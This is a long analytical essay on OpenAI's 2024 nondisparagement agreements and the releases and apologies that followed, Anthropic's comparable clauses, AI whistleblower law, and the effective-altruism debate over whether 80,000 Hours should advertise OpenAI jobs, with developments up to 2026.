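Austin Chen and Linch discussed the agreements in the conversation they recorded on 22 May, before the leaked documents appeared. Chen thought people were "making a mountain out of a molehill". He considered such contracts roughly normal in Silicon Valley, and noted that Wave, an African payments company with close ties to effective altruism, had also used nondisparagement agreements. He had ticked similar boxes on contract templates without much thought. He expected people who knew something important to say it anyway, and thought OpenAI would not dare to sue them because public opinion would turn against it.

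Linch replied that the agreements were "just obviously a chilling effect", because people who are unsure whether to speak will stay silent. This silence matters most, in Linch's view, when there is no single damning fact and each person may have seen only a small part of a pattern, which nobody can put together unless many of them talk. Linch thought the agreements had made the debate lopsided, with the best-informed people saying the least, and doubted that lawyers had come up with the terms without someone senior wanting them.

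The leaked documents are evidence against Chen's view of how normal the agreements were. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual", and Piper found only one other major company, TikTok, that did something similar. Inattention also doesn't explain why OpenAI switched to a new threat when a departing employee resisted the old one.

Chen had a stronger case on how much the agreements changed people's behaviour. A former OpenAI employee who had gone on to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, commented under the LessWrong post that fear of financial penalties had never affected their decisions. They had assumed the nondisparagement promise did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. They thought researchers stayed quiet more because of ordinary confidentiality agreements, the wish to look neutral, and the informal ways AI companies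 can make life harder for critics and their friends. But this person had sold all their equity the year before, so OpenAI had less leverage over them than over most departing employees. Linch had also raised informal pressure, telling Chen that the contract was only one part of the problem and that powerful people in Silicon Valley might go after a critic's future employers. Chen thought that sounded conspiratorial, but Piper said many of the former employees she spoke to were afraid of Altman himself.

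The agreements were probably not the main reason hundreds of former employees stayed quiet, but they made the silence misleading. Outsiders could reasonably have taken it as a sign that the former employees had no serious complaints.

### The apology and the releases

Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign, and that the clause should never have been in any document. He said of the threat to leavers' equity, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", and that anyone worried about an old agreement could contact him. The day before, an OpenAI spokesperson had told Piper that the company would not cancel units over a refusal to sign, and had implied that this was not a change in policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wondered whether that claim undermined the contracts, because if leavers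 would have kept their units anyway, OpenAI might have given them nothing in return for signing.

The documents in Vox's second report cast doubt on the apology. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, which let the company cancel units and block sales, on 10 April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the papers without Altman knowing.

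Altman's signature shows that he had the opportunity to know about the clauses, but it doesn't prove he read them. Some of his staff did not believe him. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had since moved to Anthropic, a competitor, said in a 2025 court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the company's practices and his part in them, according to Fortune (2025). Even on the kindest reading, Altman signed documents that gave OpenAI power over most of his employees' wealth without finding out what was in them.

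On 22 May, OpenAI went further than the apology and said it was removing nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It did not promise to let critics sell in tender offers, saying only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that it did not expect this to change.

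Some people doubted that the release had reached everyone. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements, of whom only five had said publicly that they were not bound. The post expressed particular concern about former employees who now worked on AI policy or safety testing, because the public relies on them to judge OpenAI candidly. It invited anyone who was not bound to say so, since each person who did would make the silence of the rest stronger evidence that they were.

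According to the replies, a person who had left OpenAI in its early, purely nonprofit days got an email lifting the ban on criticism, then realised that they were still forbidden to reveal that the ban had existed. They had to ask OpenAI for permission to say they were free to criticise it. Some emails released the person from particular promises, while others said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". The former employee at METR pointed out that, by its own terms, their agreement could change only through a document that both sides signed, so the legal status of an email was unclear.

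Piper said in the LessWrong discussion that she was "quite confident" OpenAI had released people widely. About half a dozen former employees she had already been in touch with later told her they were free, and many others had since confirmed the same. Everyone she knew of who had signed after 2019 had received a release email, except people with mutual agreements, who she said included Sutskever and probably Anthropic's leaders. People who had left earlier sometimes had to ask for a release. Her evidence is better than the count of five, which included only people who wanted to announce their release. The exception for mutual agreements still matters because it covers some of the people who knew most about how OpenAI was run.

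### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic had also used secret nondisparagement agreements. Habryka wrote on LessWrong that he was confident, based on private information, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise. He knew of no case in which it had threatened anyone's vested equity.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in July 2024 that Anthropic had never tied nondisparagement agreements to vested equity (LessWrong, *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*). He said the company had included nondisparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had been removing them since 1 June because they conflicted with its mission. He added that anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so, and that Anthropic regretted that some agreements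 had been "unclear on this point".

Habryka called this last remark "a straightforward lie", because the agreements he knew of explicitly forbade people to mention them. Neel Nanda, who had signed one, confirmed that his was quite explicit about this, though he thought McCandlish might not have known. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential agreement. Nanda also asked why the company would waive its agreements only for safety concerns, and Anthropic released him from his agreement entirely.

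Anthropic's version was much less coercive, since a person who refused to sign lost a severance payment they had not yet earned, rather than years of pay. One commenter with a startup said both standard severance templates he had received contained the same two clauses. The severance pay also makes Anthropic's agreements more likely to hold up in court, because it is a new benefit of the kind OpenAI's leavers did not get. But the secrecy misled outsiders in the same way, and Anthropic admitted to it only after Habryka raised it, several weeks after the OpenAI scandal.

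### The "Right to Warn" letter and whistleblower law

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo and Saunders signed it, and six people signed anonymously. The signatories asked the companies to stop banning criticism about risks and stop using vested pay to punish it. They also wanted an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and a culture in which staff could raise concerns publicly if they protected trade secrets. Their most radical request was that companies not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

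The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they focus on illegal conduct, and many AI risks were not yet regulated. Forum users had noticed the same limit in California's code.

In July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about the agreements. The Washington Post reported their claim that OpenAI had required staff to give up their right to whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. Amateur legal analysts on the Forum had largely missed this argument, which was promising because federal securities rules forbid companies to obstruct reports to the SEC, whatever an employee has signed.

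California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no other law. But it covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious safety incidents, and it protects reports to the authorities or inside the company, not to journalists or the public. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, covered a wider group of workers and barred employment contracts from waiving its protections, but it too dealt with reports to the government or the employer. Both measures offer little help to a researcher who, like Kokotajlo, leaves and wants to tell the public that a company is reckless.

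## Whether to work at OpenAI or advertise its jobs

### Quit, stay or join a rival

In May 2024, one Forum user pointed out that many effective altruists were deciding which big AI company to join. The resignations made that decision harder. In the thread on Sutskever's exit, someone questioned whether 80,000 Hours should still recommend OpenAI. Another user thought it would be better to have more safety-conscious people there, even if the company had "gone somewhat off the rails". Someone replied that the people who quit had surely considered this, so it was alarming that they had left anyway.

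On whether the employees had been wrong to quit, one user wrote, "From an EA-perspective - yes, maybe". But people who are burnt out or can't bear to support their employer may be better off leaving, and a resignation in protest sometimes changes an organisation's course. The resignations did not save the Superalignment team, but outsiders learned a great deal from them because Leike and Kokotajlo publicly explained why they left. Much of the later argument about working at OpenAI relied on what they said.

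One user suggested sending talented people to Anthropic instead, even to its product teams or the capabilities teams that make models more powerful, so that a safer company would win the race to AGI. Another user replied, "That sounds like the way OpenAI got started". The first user expected Anthropic to cut fewer corners once it was ahead, and thought the most important factor was whether a company's leaders cared about safety, as the Amodeis seemed to. A sceptic doubted that leaders' views would matter so much as the companies grew and needed vast investment. OpenAI's history supports the sceptic, since the company was ahead of Anthropic when it turned down its safety team's requests for chips, and its board removed its chief executive but could not keep him out.

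When Leike joined Anthropic at the end of May, one commenter called for a boycott of OpenAI. The commenter argued that effective altruists, including 80,000 Hours, should refuse to work there and explain why "clearly and forcefully", and that this would do much more good than trying to nudge the company from the inside. A boycott by one small movement would hardly have left OpenAI short of applicants, so any effect would have had to come from explaining the refusal.

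### Raemon's case for dropping OpenAI

In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, posted on 3 July 2024, Raemon (2024) asked 80,000 Hours to stop advertising any OpenAI job. The post reached 266 karma. Raemon singled out 80,000 Hours because its job board seemed to be the largest channel for effective altruists into such jobs, but wanted similar services to stop advertising them too.

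Raemon gave four main reasons. OpenAI had not delivered the computing power it promised the Superalignment team. Its secret nondisparagement agreements made it hard to find out what was happening inside the company. Helen Toner had said that Altman misled the board: the directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, Altman did not tell them that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and he repeatedly gave them false information about safety processes. Several former employees, some privately, had said that OpenAI's safety culture was not on track to handle AGI.

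Raemon still thought it might make sense for some people to work at OpenAI, if they had an explicit plan for dealing with its culture and could keep their own judgement under pressure. But Raemon thought a public job board was the wrong way to find them. Raemon did not object to 80,000 Hours publishing long articles that weighed up the decision, though the existing one seemed out of date.

To regain Raemon's trust, OpenAI would have to make a sacrifice that a company merely exploiting the movement would be very unlikely to make. Altman's departure would count, but an apology from him would not, nor would a new safety team, because OpenAI could do the minimum needed to look good. Raemon would also reconsider somewhat if Brockman, other senior leaders or new directors admitted what had gone wrong, held Altman accountable and showed that the risk of catastrophe could change the company's technical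 plans.

Ben Millwood, who broadly supported the board's existing approach, doubted that anyone at OpenAI would worry much about the listings. Raemon agreed that the movement had no bargaining power. The conditions were meant to show what would change Raemon's mind, and Raemon worried more about how the listings affected the community's own thinking. That makes the proposal easier to defend, because the case rests on how the listings affect the people who read them and doesn't depend on OpenAI noticing.

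### What 80,000 Hours kept on the board

Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, replied within two hours. He agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise work on existential safety. But he said the board did not endorse employers and sometimes listed useful jobs at organisations whose mission he disagreed with. Since the news in May, it had listed only information security and direct safety roles at OpenAI, a small share of the company's vacancies.

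Barnes argued that even a reckless company would not want its models to leak to competitors, and that the world is better off if they don't leak. He also thought safety research was worth doing, even if the researchers lacked political power and had lower priority than the people making models more capable. The argument for security is stronger, because a security engineer can succeed without OpenAI's leaders caring about catastrophe. Raemon disagreed with the security argument only weakly and did not argue further.

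Forum users argued more about research jobs. Raemon wrote that companies sometimes lie, and asked how 80,000 Hours would notice if OpenAI called a job "alignment" when it wasn't. Raemon thought there was a 60 per cent chance that one listed role, a researcher in Alignment Science, was capabilities work with some lip service to safety. The advertised tasks included writing training code, running experiments and using language models in alignment research, all of which could serve either capabilities or safety.

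Barnes answered that he already left out some OpenAI roles because he wasn't confident they were about safety, and increasingly judged roles by team. He was excited about Alignment Science and still favoured the Preparedness team. He was less sure about Safety Systems, where safety work might blend into product work. He would turn against a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, if its research did not match its description, or if OpenAI made its stated goal less focused on safety. He did not expect the team descriptions to be straightforward lies.

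The Superalignment team would have passed these tests even though its managers kept refusing it chips. It published relevant research in its first year, and its stated goal never weakened. Better tests would have included whether a team got the resources OpenAI had promised it, though Barnes would have needed insiders to tell him.

The policy was nonetheless much stricter than before. In 2023 a user named Remmelt had complained privately to 80,000 Hours that its job board advertised OpenAI jobs in IT support and general software engineering, and Anthropic jobs in product management. The charity removed one listing after each complaint. Barnes described the roles he had dropped as "more tangentially safety-related", but in February 2024 Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours had written that working in an AI lab could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles", and that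 this was the core reason for listing such jobs, as Remmelt reminded other users in the thread.

Remmelt also wrote that it had taken "the firing of the entire OpenAI superalignment team" to bring about the tighter policy. That was wrong, because OpenAI dissolved the team but did not fire everyone in it. By the count Kokotajlo gave Fortune, about half of the company's AGI safety staff were still there in August, so an applicant would still have had safety colleagues, though fewer than before.

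### Would someone else do the job anyway?

A user named JackM argued that OpenAI will fill its vacancies whether or not 80,000 Hours lists them, so it seems better for a safety-conscious person to get the job than someone who doesn't care about safety. JackM also argued that removing the listings wouldn't slow OpenAI down much, because it has so many talented researchers to choose from.

Raemon replied that being a safety-conscious person at OpenAI had not proved very helpful. Raemon expected the average recruit to do slightly more harm than good, reasoning that OpenAI is good at hiring competent people and steering them into capabilities work, and that being hired is some evidence that a person would do the job better than the next candidate. JackM thought that even a small chance of changing OpenAI from inside could be worth more than almost any other job, and that the skills to resist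 social pressure were common in effective altruism. Raemon thought these skills were so rare that even someone at the 99th percentile of the movement would not have enough of them, and that joining was worth discussing only from about the 99.5th percentile.

That percentile is a guess, and nobody in the thread had data on how earlier recruits had fared. A recruit's effect is the difference between what they do in the job and what the runner-up would have done. If the two are equally able, the recruit's concern for safety helps only if the job leaves room to act on it. In a job without that room, they differ mainly in how well they do the work the company wants, so hiring the more able one is worse if that work is harmful. JackM's argument is therefore stronger for a safety researcher who can choose what to study than for an engineer who is told what to build.

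80,000 Hours does not rely much on replaceability either. Its main advice on the subject, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), says the argument that somebody else would do the job anyway is not "that strong". High salaries and fast hiring suggest that AI companies are short of talent, so an extra applicant probably does help them get more work done. There is also a common-sense moral case against doing harmful work yourself, even if somebody else would otherwise do it. Barnes said in 2025 that if he thought a job was harmful, he would not list it in the hope that a reader would do less harm in it than someone else. He called that "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger".

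### Who needs a job board to find OpenAI?

Elizabeth, another user, accepted for the sake of argument that some people could do useful safety work at OpenAI, but asked why they would need 80,000 Hours to tell them about it. She argued that OpenAI was the most publicised AI company in the world, so someone who learned of its jobs only from the board was unlikely to contribute much to safety. She thought the listing might sway somebody who was hesitating, but mainly because the charity's reputation would make OpenAI look better. She made an exception for security specialists, who might not have thought of applying.

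Jeff Kaufman, who argued with Elizabeth at length, was not convinced that seeing OpenAI's safety jobs on the board would change anyone's plans for the better. He saw little value in listing them, but not much harm either. Neither of them gave the modest reply to Elizabeth that people who have heard of OpenAI may not know a particular team is hiring. But a newsletter or a careers adviser could tell them that too, and an adviser could ask whether they were suited to working there.

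Elizabeth also objected that a job board should not host a company that had held its employees' earned pay hostage. Kaufman called OpenAI's behaviour pretty terrible but thought that was separate from whether the work did good. He noted that some government jobs are badly paid and graduate students are often at the mercy of their supervisors, yet both paths can be worth taking. Elizabeth replied that low pay is "written right on the tin", whereas OpenAI had misled people about what they were agreeing to and "can't be trusted to hold to any deal". Kaufman agreed that this counted against OpenAI but did not think it ruled the company out.

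Elizabeth was right that the two matters are connected. A researcher who joins expecting chips, colleagues and time for safety work is relying on promises by the same employer. Rebecca, another commenter, pointed out that a newcomer would be very surprised to find that internal politics and the missing computing power had kept predecessors from doing their jobs. This is a reason to doubt OpenAI's description of a research job in particular, though it does not justify a permanent ban on every employer that has treated staff badly.

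### Does a listing endorse the employer?

Kaufman defended Barnes's distinction between endorsing roles and endorsing organisations. He thought even "endorsed" was too strong for the roles on the board, since a job had only to be plausibly one of the best opportunities for the right person. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought readers would take a listing as approval despite any disclaimer, because the 80,000 Hours brand is about doing good with your career and the charity does approve of many of the employers it lists. He suggested splitting the board into one section for organisations the charity was happy to stand behind and a broader one for any job that might have a large impact. If the charity wanted only the broader list, he thought it should publish that list under another name.

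Cotton-Barratt expected that a survey would find at least a tenth of readers saw a listing as some kind of endorsement, and said he would think better of the existing approach if it found fewer. Nobody reported running such a survey. The best evidence in the thread came from Yonatan Cale, who said that effective altruists, himself included, had regularly treated the board as a concrete path to impact despite the disclaimers. The line at the top of the board encouraged this by describing the jobs as "Handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems". Kaufman said he too would divide the board if many of its readers were newcomers who ignored disclaimers.

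Oliver Habryka was wary of treating readers as unsophisticated, though he came to like the idea of separate sections. He mainly wanted 80,000 Hours to be willing to say harsh things about an employer. Cotton-Barratt preferred some public courtesy, because blunt criticism can turn a small quarrel into a large one, and a company may treat applicants with suspicion if their adviser has called it hostile. Habryka thought 80,000 Hours worked like a rating agency, which is useless if it cannot give bad ratings. He added that people had trusted what effective altruists said about FTX and had suffered for it.

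They then each drafted the warning. Habryka compared working at OpenAI to joining a large tobacco company in order to reduce its harm, and advised against any job there outside security and safety. Cotton-Barratt kept the tobacco comparison but added that thoughtful people disagreed about whether to slow AI down, and that it was "not obviously good" to help OpenAI with its mission. Both drafts also mentioned the resources that safety teams had not received and the pressure on people who left. Habryka disagreed with Cotton-Barratt's version but found it defensible. By then they were arguing less about manners than about how harmful OpenAI was.

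### How the warning changed

80,000 Hours published something much milder. Barnes revised the note beside OpenAI's listings on 5 July and again by 8 August 2024.

| | Before 5 July | 5 July | 8 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of OpenAI | "leading" company | "leading" company | "frontier" company |
| The listed jobs | No comment | "We recommend specific positions" | "We post specific opportunities" |
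| Other jobs at OpenAI | No comment | Not necessarily recommended | Not necessarily recommended |
| Introduction to the careers article | "considerations" | "considerations" | "concerns about doing harm" |
| OpenAI's conduct | "news stories relating to their safety work" | Not mentioned | "concerns around OpenAI's HR practices" |

The July version fixed the most obvious problem by making clear that approving of one job did not mean approving of the rest of the company. The August version stopped calling OpenAI "leading", which Raemon had thought flattering, and replaced "recommend" with "post". Barnes said he kept it short so that people would read it and follow the links.

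Raemon called the August text an improvement. Neel Nanda also liked it, but noticed that the phrase about HR practices linked to a report on clauses that discouraged staff from talking to regulators. He would rather warn a friend that OpenAI had been willing to threaten millions of dollars of pay that staff had already earned. "HR practices" is a very soft name for that. Leaving out the broken promise of computing power is a more serious problem, because safety researchers need to know about it before applying.

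The charity's longer advice also became more cautious. Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, told the Forum on 30 August that 80,000 Hours had decided in May to revise this advice because the past year's events had made the charity more concerned about such jobs. In the 2023 version, 80,000 Hours listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance as an advantage and said that "many" roles had high potential to reduce risks. In the revised version, it changed "many" to "some" and said that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join.

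### Listings and advice in 2025 and 2026

The dispute resumed in 2025, when 80,000 Hours released a video about a scenario in which AI might wipe out humanity. Geoffrey Miller asked why the charity still advertised jobs at the companies creating that danger, including, he said, jobs in capabilities and lobbying. Barnes asked him which jobs he meant, because the job board's policy was not to post capabilities roles at frontier companies. Another commenter had clicked through from the video and found that three of the top five jobs were at such companies, while the article on whether to work there was much harder to find. The commenter suggested putting those jobs in a separate category, or having readers answer a few questions first, as people do before buying a risky investment. Cotton-Barratt had proposed something similar a year earlier.

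On 28 February 2026, after OpenAI agreed to put its models on the U.S. Department of War's classified network, Nick again asked 80,000 Hours to remove every OpenAI role (*OpenAI from Non-profit to deal with the U.S. Department of War*, 2026). One commenter quoted 80,000 Hours' 2015 list of the most harmful jobs, which ranked weapons research sixth. A user called Dicentra replied that the case for working at OpenAI had long since stopped depending on trust in the company. Dicentra thought a good safety team mattered because OpenAI might build the most powerful entity that has ever existed.

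NickLaing replied that he had never seen an organisation state this argument openly, and that applicants should hear it along with a warning that OpenAI had repeatedly proved untrustworthy. He was right about the warning, but 80,000 Hours comes close to stating the argument. It says people in safety, governance and security roles can reduce risk even if their employer "overall is making things more dangerous". It tells readers to avoid most other jobs at these companies, including sales, communications and operations, unless they trust the leadership enough to "feel awesome" about it. It also advises anyone who joins to keep friends outside the company and be ready to quit.

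In September 2026 that page still described the leading companies "as of summer 2024", and its account of OpenAI's fight over its structure stopped in 2025. This is a weakness in advice that tells people to judge each employer by its recent conduct. In July 2026, in 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board*, Barnes announced that the board would stop posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because he thought AI might transform the world within five years. Since the board's previous shift towards AI in 2025, about 88 per cent of its users had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to transformative AI. The choice of which AI employers to list now affects a larger share of the jobs that experienced readers see there.

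*What should you do next?*, a 2026 page by 80,000 Hours for viewers of its video about OpenAI, also encourages staff at frontier companies to use "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI. In the first, some current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and won clarifications and commitments. The other two are Kokotajlo and Jade Leung, who now has a senior post at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The page cites both for what they did after leaving, so they are better evidence that working at OpenAI can be useful experience than that people can steer the company from within.

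Other parts of the movement still advertise jobs at OpenAI too. In mid-2026 Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, on the movement's main website, listed a researcher job in Alignment Science, the same kind of role that Raemon and Barnes had argued about two years before. The listing offered a base salary of $250,000 to $445,000 and carried the label "Direct high impact on an important cause", with no warning about the company. The board gave the same label to a job modelling threats for the Preparedness team, although by July there was a dispute over whether that team still existed. According to the AI-written text of the Alignment Science listing, the research "translates directly into deployed models". An applicant could not tell from the listing whether this meant making products safer or doing product work labelled as alignment research.
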